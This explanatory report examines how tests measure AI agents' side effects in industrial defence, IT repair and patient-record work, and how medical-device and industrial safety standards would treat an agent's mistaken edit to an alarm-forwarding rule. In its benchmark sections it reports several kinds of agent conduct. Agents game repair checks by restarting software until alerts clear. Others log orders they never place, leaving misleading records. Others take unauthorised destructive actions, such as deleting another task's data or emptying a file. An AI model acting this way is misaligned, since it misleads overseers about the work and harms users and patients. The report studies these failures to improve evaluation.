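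## What tests show about agents doing operations and clinical work

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cause damage, at least on the tasks they include. In 2026 researchers tested agents that defended an industrial network, repaired computer services and placed orders in patient records. Most of these tests measured whether the agent did its job, and only some checked what else it had changed.

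### A defence agent that can restart a water process

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to defend a small industrial network against intruders. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, they built a software replica of the network, which has two water tanks, a controller for each tank, two computers with operator screens and one engineering workstation. The agent is a small neural network, not a language model, and it learned by trial and error, with a penalty for each bad outcome.

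Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets. One covers traffic between network segments, and the others cover traffic to and from the three computers and two controllers. The agent cannot see an intruder directly, so it has to infer from these counts how far an attack has progressed. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its login credentials and network address, which can briefly interrupt the process.

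Le and Stadler recorded about 14 days of traffic while they attacked the replica. They used the recordings to build a faster simulation and trained the agent in it. At each step, a tank process that the intruder has corrupted adds 10 to the agent's penalty, and a computer that the intruder has reached adds up to 3.5. Resetting a computer adds 2 and resetting a tank process adds 3, whether or not the reset was necessary. The penalty for needlessly resetting a tank process is therefore less than a third of the penalty for leaving a corrupted one alone for one step.

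These costs favour restarts on fairly weak evidence. For comparison, Le and Stadler tested a simple rule that restarts a process when the expected cost of corruption passes a threshold based on the cost of a restart. If the threshold is 3, the rule calls for a restart once the estimated chance of corruption exceeds 30%. Just above that level, about seven restarts in ten would be unnecessary.

That may be acceptable for a water tank that tolerates a short interruption. It is harder to justify for the operator screens, because the scoring includes no penalty for time when an operator can't see the tanks. A plant could add one, but someone would have to decide how bad a minute without that view is compared with a minute under attack.

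The researchers then tested the trained agent on the software replica in 20 runs against each of three types of attacker. The best version performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the intruder directly, though it did worse on the replica than in the simulation. The agent has not yet controlled physical equipment. Le and Stadler plan a trial on an industrial testbed and leave operational safety to future work.

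Their results give the total cost of each run but not the number of needless restarts. Every run also included an attacker, so the results cannot show how often the agent would restart healthy equipment on an ordinary day. Another weakness, which Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, is that the best version relies on a model of how the attacker behaves, and a real intruder may behave differently.

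*An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that defends a simulated hospital network. Its designers give it a point when two gateway computers have had no failed logins for five seconds, and take a point away when the gateways appear to be under attack. Neither score depends on whether the hospital's equipment still works, so an agent could score well by blocking every connection to the gateways, including those from the hospital's own technicians.

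### Repairing IT systems

Language-model agents that repair computer services are closer to the agents a hospital's IT department might use. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 90 problems, building on two earlier tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Each problem runs on a live group of servers with simulated users. The researchers introduce a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk, and the agent has to name the cause and repair it. The agent can read logs and performance data and run any command, including those that delete things, in kubectl, the standard tool for controlling this type of system.

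Repair rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent, its model and whether the researchers added minor unrelated faults as a distraction. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 most often both found the right cause and fixed the problem, doing so in 60.7% of runs without distractions and 53.7% with them. On types of failure that the older tests did not include, such as hardware faults, it did both in only 28.2% of runs without distractions. More recent models may do better.

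After a wrong diagnosis, agents still fixed the problem in 22 to 62% of cases. Some kept investigating and corrected themselves, while others recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the fault. On an alarm server, this might restore the service without removing the cause, and the fault could return at a worse time.

An agent can also pass a test by clearing the warning without fixing the problem. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting the software until the alert cleared, even though the defect remained. SREGym is designed to prevent this by checking the live system instead of the alerts.

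One SREGym problem combines two faults. The first makes users' requests fail, and the second stops a service that staff use to observe the system. The agent is supposed to prioritize users' requests, since users don't notice the loss of the observation service. This makes sense for a website, but nurses and patients in a hospital need the monitoring itself, so an agent with the same priorities could leave the more dangerous fault until last.

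SREGym's main results do not include a rate of harmful side effects. Its final check tests whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy, so an agent that disabled an unrelated alert while fixing the fault could still pass.

### Working in patient records

MedAgentBench, published in 2025, gave agents 300 tasks in a simulated patient record, mostly single steps such as finding a laboratory value or placing an order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 100 tasks based on real consultations between doctors. Each task takes an average of 27 tool calls. The agent can search the record and create medication and test orders, referrals, appointments and messages. It works on an isolated copy of de-identified data, so its actions don't affect patients.

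GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28.0% on all three attempts. When agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct order in their notes but never created it. A doctor who read the note would think the test or medicine was on its way. The main results don't include a rate for harmful orders.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, examined whether MedAgentBench's own grading catches unsafe work. Ghafouri copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy. In 38 copies, the error was to delete a laboratory check required before an order, such as checking a patient's potassium level before ordering a dose of potassium, but keep the order. The original grader passed all 38. AI models that judged only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones either, and they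 flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe. They became much more accurate when they could see the agent's actions and the data the record system had returned.

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured damage to the medical record. They adapted MedAgentBench's tasks so that the agent's tools sometimes failed, for instance by returning old data or another patient's results. They counted "unsafe states", meaning changes to the record that the task did not permit. In the 202 trials per model that combined a tool failure with a task requiring a change to the record, Llama-3.1-8B left an unsafe state in 125 (62%) and Qwen3.5-9B in 36 (18%). These are small, freely available models, and the researchers caused the tool failures deliberately, so the figures do not predict how a leading model would perform in a hospital.

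MedGuard is software that checks the data an agent reads and the changes it makes. With it, the small model Phi-4-mini completed 14.1% of the trials with tool failures correctly and safely, up from 6.7%. But unsafe states also rose, from 22 to 71 of the 202 trials that required a change. A hospital that looked only at the completion rate would conclude that MedGuard had made this agent safer.

MedGuard worked well against one error, duplicate orders. Sometimes a server saves an order but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees a failure and may send the order again. With a simple instruction to retry, Qwen3-8B created duplicates in 51 of 60 such trials, but it created none with MedGuard.

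### Finishing the task and causing harm

Three other tests count harm during tasks that the agent completes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harmful success". In one example, a user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without duplicating them. The agent meets the request by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. Checking only the combined file would not reveal the harm.

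*ClashBench* (2026) covers agents that need something another task is already using, such as memory or disk space. In its opening example, an agent has no room to install a program, so it clears a folder, deleting a large dataset another agent has just downloaded. On a central station, the deleted files could be the alarm log staff need to trace a bad setting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests office work with email, calendars and support tickets, and counts every change the user did not authorise.

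| Test | Tasks | What counts as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 command-line and coding tasks | A side effect defined in advance, such as a deleted file | Task done in 95.1% of runs; done with harm in 58.2% |
| *ClashBench* | Conflicts over computing resources | Another running task fails | Task done with harm in 44.5% of runs |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 office tasks | An unauthorised change | Task done in 89.2% of runs; unauthorised change in 15.2% |

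None of these percentages is a rate for everyday work. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each task until an agent completed it and caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples. *ClashBench* puts a conflict into every case. The office tasks all contain a trap, and 45 of them are ambiguous requests that the agent should have asked about before changing anything. Without those 45, agents made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of the runs in which they met the goal. The rate could be much lower in ordinary maintenance, where most tasks contain no trap.

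The tests suggest that how often agents succeed and how often they do harm can vary independently. In the office tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the user's goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

More capable models do not necessarily avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues used weaker models to find tasks that led to harm, then tried those tasks on stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it completed fewer than 45% of the tasks without causing the harm.

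### A thousand repairs: an invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital's IT agent carries out 1,000 repairs in a year and restores the service in 950 of them, a success rate of 95%. Ten of those 950 repairs, or 1% of all repairs, also leave a monitoring fault, such as an alarm that no longer reaches a nurse's phone.

Staff know about the 50 failed repairs because the service is still down, and a technician can take over. They have no reason to check the 10 successful repairs that left a monitoring fault. The agent's success rate is still 95%, although only 940 repairs were both successful and harmless.

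Suppose a second agent restores the service 900 times and leaves one monitoring fault. Its success rate is lower, at 90%, and technicians have to finish 50 more repairs by hand, but it causes nine fewer silent failures. A hospital could reasonably prefer the second agent, but couldn't tell that from the success rates.

The harm also depends on how long each fault lasts. If staff take 30 days to find each of the first agent's 10 faults, the faults last a total of 300 days in a year, so the hospital has an average of nearly one fault at any time. If staff test the alarms after every repair and find each fault within an hour, the total is at most 10 hours.

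A small test could easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of repairs leave a monitoring fault, a test of 90 repairs has about a 40% chance of showing none, so a convincing safety claim would need far more trials.

### Testing whether alarms still work

None of these tests measures whether an alarm still reaches a person after an agent has finished its work. PhysicianBench leaves out waveforms such as heart tracings, and its agents have no tools for changing a monitor's settings. Le and Stadler's replica has operator screens but no human operator, so it cannot test whether one would miss something. The tests do not measure how long staff would take to discover the damage, or how often human technicians would cause the same damage on the same tasks. Without that comparison, they can neither confirm nor refute Amazon's claim that mistakes are no more common with AI tools.

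The definition of harm would also need to include missing actions. Zhan and colleagues count a missing action as a failed task but not as an unsafe state. In monitoring, a missing action can be dangerous, as when the analyst at MISO forgot to turn the automatic runs back on.

Researchers could adapt existing methods to test for this. They could record every alarm limit, pause and forwarding rule on a copy of a hospital's alarm server, then give an agent ordinary repairs to do on it. Once the agent reported that it was done, they would compare the settings with the recorded ones and send a simulated alarm from each bed to a test phone. As in Chen and colleagues' test, the agent should not see these checks in advance. If the repairs came from the hospital's maintenance records, the measured rate would be closer to the everyday rate than if the tasks were designed to cause trouble.

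## How clinical software is assured, and what hospital configuration escapes

Companies that sell monitoring equipment have to show that their products handle alarms reliably. After installation, the hospital decides which alarms go to which phones, and fewer rules apply to that decision.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A central station sends high-priority heart alarms to a server, where a rule forwards them to the phone of the patient's nurse. Nurses complain that some alarms arrive twice, so the hospital asks its IT maintenance agent to stop the duplicates. The agent notices that the alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, arrives under two names, and edits the rule to ignore one of them. Older transmitters on one ward send only the ignored name, so nurses there stop getting this alarm on their phones, though it still sounds at the central station.

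### What the manufacturer has to show

In the US, alarm-forwarding software is a medical device. FDA's *Product Classification* places it in Class II, the middle of three risk categories, under a code for networks of patient monitors. The classification also marks devices under that code as life-sustaining or life-supporting. Central stations from Mindray and Nihon Kohden received clearance under the same code in 2025, according to RegDataLab's *MSX*, which republishes FDA data.

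In September 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared TigerConnect Alarm Management, which forwards alarms from monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps to phones. The company had to show that its software was substantially equivalent to products already on the market. The software's stated purpose is to provide a "secondary alert" that does not replace the alarm on the original device. TigerConnect's engineers and the hospital together configure which alarms go to which users.

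If alarm forwarding fails, the original device should still alert someone. But *Evaluation Background*, published by the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, explains that hospitals forward alarms because the responsible caregiver can't always hear the device. A hospital that had removed its telemetry technicians might have only the forwarded message as a warning, although the manufacturer never offered the software for use as the sole warning.

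Manufacturers generally analyse such hazards under ISO 14971, an international standard last revised in 2019. They define the product's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then work out how each hazard could harm a patient. With forwarding software, a message about a dangerous heart rhythm could reach nobody, and treatment could start late. Manufacturers estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce any risk they find unacceptable. They should change the design where they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions only as a last resort. They also have to revise the analysis when experience with the product reveals a new risk.

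This process could prevent the agent's mistake. The manufacturer could make the software reject any rule that leaves a high-priority alarm without a recipient. It could instead tell hospitals in the manual to test every change, but that works only if the agent or a member of staff follows the manual. ISO 14971 requires a reasoned choice between such measures but doesn't prescribe which to choose. It also doesn't settle whether an AI agent's edit counts as foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that did its analysis in 2020 had little reason to consider agents, but hospitals are now trying them, so this excuse is weaker.

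A separate standard, IEC 62304, covers how the manufacturer develops and maintains the software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, taking into account any safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Possible harm | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or a risk that outside protection makes acceptable | Plan the work, record requirements, test the system, control versions, resolve reported problems |
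| B | Non-serious injury | Also design the overall structure, check each unit and test how the units work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for each unit and apply stricter checks to it |

The class of alarm-forwarding software can depend on how much the manufacturer relies on the original alarm. TigerConnect describes its product as "Enhanced" software, an FDA documentation level for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury if nothing else protected the patient.

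No class's requirements would detect the agent's edit, because the agent does not change the manufacturer's code and the server correctly follows the new rule. The standard also excludes validation and final release, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so even the manufacturer needs other procedures to show that the finished product meets users' needs.

The published version of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 edition with an amendment from 2015. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes*, a vendor's summary, reports that the second edition was still a draft in mid-2026 and may not appear until 2029. The July draft puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

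The manufacturer's duties work better when the fault is in the product than when it is in a hospital's configuration. In December 2015 Ascom started a recall of alarm-messaging software whose backup module would not automatically take over from the main one, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Ascom Mobile Monitoring Gateway* (2016). The company could warn every customer with the affected versions. If one hospital has a wrong forwarding rule, the manufacturer may never know, and it has no faulty product to recall.

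### How the alarm standard treats a lost alarm

IEC 60601-1-8 covers the alarms themselves. A high-priority alarm calls for an immediate response, a medium-priority alarm for a prompt one, and a low-priority alarm for awareness. *Medical electrical equipment*, from the British standards body BSI, notes that the standard does not prescribe the priority of any particular alarm. Manufacturers assign priorities through their risk analysis.

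The current text combines the 2006 edition with amendments from 2012 and 2020. In the latest amendment, IEC (2020) distinguishes three ways of sending alarms to other equipment:

- A distributed information system displays alarms elsewhere without guaranteeing delivery. A one-way pager is an example, and it has to carry a warning that staff must not rely on it for alarms.
- A distributed alarm system confirms each handover from one part to the next, or raises a technical alarm if it can't.
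- A distributed alarm system with operator confirmation also lets the nurse accept or reject responsibility. If the nurse rejects the alarm or does not respond, the system can send it to someone else.

If a connection or a remote component of a distributed alarm system fails, the system has to raise a technical alarm at all relevant receivers. If staff have silenced all sound on a bedside device and its connection then breaks, the device has to turn the sound back on. These requirements would help if the agent had accidentally shut down the forwarding server of such a system.

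They would probably not help with the edited rule. The central station's message still reaches the server, but the server is configured not to forward it. No connection has failed, no nurse has rejected the alarm or left it unanswered, and there is no delivery to confirm because the server never tries to send the message.

If a system offers remote controls, the standard also requires that the hospital be able to restrict access to them and that clinical users be unable to change those restrictions. This could stop a nurse from changing the configuration through a phone, but it would not stop an agent that the hospital had given an administrator's account.

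A log could help staff find the edit later. IEC 60601-1-8 describes an optional log for the hospital that records alarm settings and every change to them, and that nobody can edit or delete. The standard defines alarm settings to include any value that determines how the alarm system works, so a forwarding rule would plausibly count if the server is part of that system. Someone would still have to read the log, and old entries may disappear when it is full.

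An agent that instead turned off the tachycardia alarm at the central station could leave less evidence. While an alarm is off or paused, equipment may stop processing the signal that would trigger it, and IEC notes that the log then cannot record the alarm condition. The log might show when the alarm was turned off but not how many dangerous rhythms followed. After the forwarding edit, the central station would still detect each episode, so staff could count the messages that should have gone out.

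### What falls to the hospital

IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) explains that the forwarding software directs each alarm according to an assignment protocol the hospital sets. It also separates the protections that manufacturers build into equipment from those the hospital has to provide, including its policies and procedures. Guarding against the agent's edit is therefore the hospital's responsibility.

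This guidance accompanies the 2010 edition of IEC 80001-1, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices on shared networks. The 2021 edition also covers connected health software. A hospital that follows the standard assesses a system's risks before connecting it and again when changing it. In the invented case, the assessment could lead someone to ask which names each ward's transmitters send. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or national rule requires it.

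England has made a similar assessment compulsory. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products, and that both must assess the risks. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* traces the legal duty to the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and apply the same process when it modifies a system. An English hospital should therefore have a clinician involved before an edit goes live, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

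Clinical safety officers warned in January 2025 that healthcare organisations' past failure to follow the standards could put patients at risk, according to a news summary in Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the end of the consultation.

The US has no direct equivalent to DCB0160. Its federal health-IT office publishes the SAFER Guides, recommended practices for electronic health records that were last revised in 2025. They advise hospitals to test changes and connections between systems, and to keep checking them in use. Medicare's programme for health-record technology requires hospitals to attest that they have assessed themselves against the guides each year, but not that they have adopted every practice. A hospital could complete the assessment without examining its alarm-forwarding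 server, because the guides mainly cover the patient record.

Accreditation rules are more specific about alarms. From 2014 the Joint Commission phased in requirements for hospitals to identify their most important alarms and decide who may change them or turn them off. Hospitals also had to check that alarms had the right settings, worked and were noticeable to staff. The commission reorganised its safety goals in January 2026, so the current wording may differ. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but many hospitals use it to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. A policy on who may change alarms would help in the invented case only if the hospital treated forwarding rules as alarm settings and applied the policy to agents.

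| Safeguard | Legal force | Likely effect on the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard; manufacturers use it to support FDA clearance | Could prevent it, if the product rejects unsafe rules |
| IEC 62304 | Same | None, because the code is unchanged |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Same | Would not prevent it; a log could help staff find it |
| IEC 80001-1 | Voluntary for hospitals | Could prevent it, if staff assess the change |
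| DCB0160 | Compulsory in England | Could prevent it, if staff assess the change |
| SAFER Guides | Recommendations, with a yearly self-assessment for Medicare | Could detect it, if tests include alarm forwarding |
| Joint Commission alarm requirements | Condition of accreditation | Could prevent or detect it, if they cover forwarding rules |

Few of these measures would limit the harm while the wrong rule is in place. The central station's alarm is the main remaining protection.

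### Where the FDA's authority ends

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. As of late 2026, the FDA regulates software that analyses heart signals, raises alarms or forwards them for patient monitoring. In 2016 Congress excluded several other types of software from the definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration and programs that only transfer, store or display data from devices.

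An alarm can pass through both regulated and unregulated products. TigerConnect's forwarding software needed clearance, but the company describes the messaging service that carries its alerts and the phones that display them as "non-regulated". TigerConnect also relies on the hospital's nurse-call system or electronic record to identify each patient's nurse. A mistake in those assignments could send an alarm to the wrong person even if the regulated software works as designed.

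The device rules also exclude some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. A program that suggests treatments based on a patient's written history might qualify, but not one that detects ventricular tachycardia in a tracing. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

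Manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes to a device in advance. For an AI function, the manufacturer might describe how it will retrain the model on new data and test the result, and what risks the change could bring. It can then make the change without a new submission if it follows the authorised plan. This arrangement does not cover changes a hospital makes, such as editing a forwarding rule.

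An agent that maintains a hospital's servers most likely isn't a medical device, even if one of the servers forwards alarms, because general IT maintenance is not a medical purpose. An agent sold specifically to decide which heart alarms nurses should receive could be one, because it would perform part of the monitoring, and the FDA could reasonably regulate it.

The manufacturer might also use an agent to modify the forwarding product itself. The FDA reminded TigerConnect that it must review, approve and document design changes even when they need no new clearance. The agency has since replaced the regulation its letter cited, but the new one also requires manufacturers to control design changes. Federal quality rules could therefore cover an agent's work at the manufacturer, while little more than hospital policy governs an agent that configures the same product at an American hospital.

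### Who has to report a failure

A US hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer if a medical device may have caused or contributed to it. Hospitals normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The duty covers user error, so a death after the agent's edit could be reportable. If a nurse noticed the missing alarms before anyone was hurt, the hospital would not have to report the event. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but here the product has not malfunctioned.

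Reporting duties are even weaker for some other hospital software. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga. The hospital used Sentri7, AI software that looks for missing drugs by comparing medication cabinet records with patients' charts. In about June 2025, colleagues noticed that a nurse was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations.

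An order from the Tennessee Board of Nursing states that a hospital audit found about five instances in which the Sentri7 software had not flagged missing drugs, as well as other inconsistencies it should have flagged. The software apparently failed silently, and colleagues noticed the danger first.

The cause remains disputed. According to the order, Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which sells the software, did not discuss Erlanger but said there is no such phase, because the company trains Sentri7 on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. One outside specialist suspected user error, and another suggested that such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. The hospital declined to comment.

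According to CBS News, researchers had reported in 2022 that the software, then under another name, found all 22 nurses already known to have taken drugs at ten hospitals, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead researcher worked for the company that owned the software. Good results on known cases also don't show that a new installation has the right data or settings, much as FDA clearance of an alarm server doesn't show that each hospital's rules are correct.

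Hospitals don't have to tell anyone that they use this type of software or that it has malfunctioned. They must report lost or stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those confidential reports need not mention the software. The public learned of the apparent failure only because the nursing board disciplined the nurse. Without his case, other hospitals that use Sentri7 might have had no reason to check their own installations.

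In August 2026, ECRI opened a voluntary route for such reports by expanding its Problem Reporting Network, which has accepted reports about medical devices and other technology since 1972 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The network now also accepts confidential reports of suspected AI errors in clinical or operational use, whether or not they reached a patient. The agent's edit should qualify as such an error. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a safety risk.

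ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The most common tools were programs that write up consultations, so the survey is weak evidence about IT agents. But if a third of these specialists don't know whether they have seen an error, a voluntary reporting network will miss many. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026.

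### Would ordinary change control be enough?

Hospitals may not need new rules for agents if they apply their existing change control. A person could have made the same edit as an agent, and the same checks would apply. Amazon made a similar argument about its outage.

In the invented case, whether anyone notices the risk depends largely on who reviews the edit. An IT manager would see a harmless-looking one-line change that removes a duplicate name. A clinical engineer might know that one ward still uses older transmitters, but the request would go to that engineer only if the hospital had already classed forwarding rules as safety-related. Many organisations also let staff make routine changes without individual approval, and removing duplicate messages could easily count as routine.

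Testing could catch the mistake even if the reviewer missed it, but one test alarm would not be enough. If staff simulated a stopped heart, the message would arrive and the test would pass despite the mistake. A hospital with 12 types of high-priority heart alarm and 10 wards would need 120 tests to cover every combination, and more if equipment differs within a ward. Software could quickly send these simulated alarms to a test phone. The hospital could also run last month's alarms through the old and new rules on a separate copy of the server, list every alarm that the new rule no longer forwards, and have a clinician check that each was a true duplicate. This comparison would miss any alarm type that had not occurred on the ward that month, so the simulated alarms would still be useful.

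As with the effort to reduce false oxygen alarms, a drop in messages would not show that the change was safe. Restoring the old rule may take only seconds, but nobody will do it until they suspect a problem.

Change control could therefore have prevented this mistake, but it is hard to make sure that it is applied. The English safety officers' warning suggests that even a legal duty does not guarantee this, and Amazon's engineers skipped a second approval that was normally required. An agent makes this harder, because a manager could approve "remove duplicate alerts" before the agent has decided which line to edit.

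A separate test server, like the test computer Olympic bought after its accident, would address this if the agent had no access to the live server and staff installed exactly the version they had approved. The same restriction would help with human technicians, so the case for it doesn't depend on assumptions specific to AI. But none of the standards or rules described here clearly requires an American hospital to set up its alarm forwarding this way.

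## How industrial safety rules treat alarms, and what they say about AI

A hospital can forward alarms to nurses' phones without estimating how often the forwarding will fail. At refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, engineers usually estimate the chance that each automatic safeguard will fail when needed, and they test the equipment often enough to keep that chance low. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much protection a plant loses when an AI agent, or anyone else, disables an alarm.

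### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed. It covers electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but regulators in several countries treat the standards as good practice.

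In a hypothetical fuel tank, the ordinary control system stops the filling pump when the tank is full. If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has ten minutes to stop the pump. If the operator doesn't, a safety instrumented system with its own level sensor closes a valve on the inlet pipe.

Closing that valve is a safety function, and IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, each level covers a range of average probabilities of failure on demand. For the tank, that is the chance that the valve stays open when the fuel level is too high.

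| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 failure in 100 demands and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The failures that matter most are those that stop the function from working without the equipment reporting a fault. Engineers call them dangerous undetected failures. The valve looks ready but would not close, so this is a silent failure. For a simple system without spare parts working in parallel, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly:

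dangerous undetected failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a valve that jams at a random moment stays jammed, on average, for half the test interval before a test finds it. Suppose the valve jams 0.000001 times an hour, or about once in 114 years. If the company tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails to close when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. That is about one failure in 230 demands, which is in the level 2 band.

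With monthly tests, the same equipment would reach about 0.0004, in the level 3 band. With a test every five years, the figure would be 0.022, in the level 1 band. The valve is equally likely to jam in each case, but a jam can go unnoticed for longer when tests are less frequent.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair it at once. It also covers only random breakdowns, not programming errors or wrong settings, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore doesn't let a company claim a level from the formula alone. It also prescribes methods for designing, checking and changing software, and these become stricter at higher levels. An agent's mistaken edit would be a programming or settings error, so those methods would be the standard's main protection against it.

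### Keeping the safety system separate

IEC 61511 requires a company to keep the safety instrumented system independent enough that a fault in the ordinary control system doesn't disable it. In practice, the two systems usually have separate sensors and controllers. The standard also covers bypasses, which technicians use to switch off a safety function during a test or repair. The company has to control who can set a bypass, make it visible to operators, limit how long it lasts and arrange other protection in the meantime.

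A control-room alarm usually counts as part of the ordinary control system, because SCADA or a similar system produces it. IEC 61511 lets a company claim that a safeguard in ordinary control reduces the risk of an accident by a factor of at most 10. To claim more for an alarm, the company has to build it to the standard for safety instrumented systems. Even then, an operator has to notice the alarm, understand it and act in time.

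Another standard, IEC 62682, covers alarm management in the process industries. It reserves alarms for conditions that need a timely response, and the company should work out in advance what the operator should do about each one. Operators may temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, but they should have a list of those they have silenced. Permanent changes go through change control.

Separation protects the tank well against an agent that works only on the SCADA server. The agent could stop the alarm, but the valve should still close. That protection is much weaker if the company lets the same agent maintain both systems, or if engineers program the safety controller from a computer that the agent can reach.

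### How much protection one alarm provides

To judge several safeguards together, engineers use layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by each safeguard's chance of failing. Suppose the tank's ordinary control fails to stop the pump once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm or responds too late 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100.

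| | Alarm working | Alarm disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pump fails to stop | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Operator does not stop it | 1 time in 10 | Every time |
| Safety system does not close the valve | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Tank overflows | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |

If each tank overflowed once in 1,000 years on average, a company with 100 such tanks would expect an overflow every ten years instead of every hundred. The lost protection would be hard to notice, because several years could pass at any one tank before the pump next failed to stop.

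The risk depends heavily on how long the alarm stays disabled. Suppose maintenance mistakes silence this alarm once in ten years on average, and the company tests it once a year. By the same formula as for the valve, the alarm would be off about 5% of the time, and the tank would overflow about once in 6,900 years. With a monthly check, like the one US pipeline companies have to make, it would overflow about once in 9,600 years. The monthly check removes most of the added risk, even though the agent or technician makes just as many mistakes.

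Multiplying the figures is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An alarm and a safety system that share a level sensor do not fail independently, because one broken sensor disables both. The same is true of two systems that one agent has changed based on the same wrong assumption. If an earlier change had disabled both the alarm and the safety system in 1 out of 100 pump failures, the tank would overflow about once in 900 years. It would overflow less often if the alarm were lost permanently but the safety system remained independent.

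A hospital ward usually has no equivalent of the inlet valve. If the tank had no safety system, it would overflow once in 100 years with a working alarm and once in 10 years without one. Patients also deteriorate far more often than once in 10 years, so a ward has much less time to find a disabled alarm before someone needs it.

The 1 in 10 chance of missing an alarm is an engineering convention, not a measurement of a particular control room. An operator who faces many false alarms or has only two minutes to respond could do much worse. Real plants also differ from the assumptions used in these calculations. A layer calculation based on Olympic's drawings would have counted its unreliable relief valve as a safeguard.

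### Why an agent cannot easily earn such a figure

A company that wanted to rely on an agent as one of these layers would need to know the agent's failure rate. An agent has no parts whose wear could be used to calculate that rate, so the evidence would have to come largely from trials.

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failure on each trial is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

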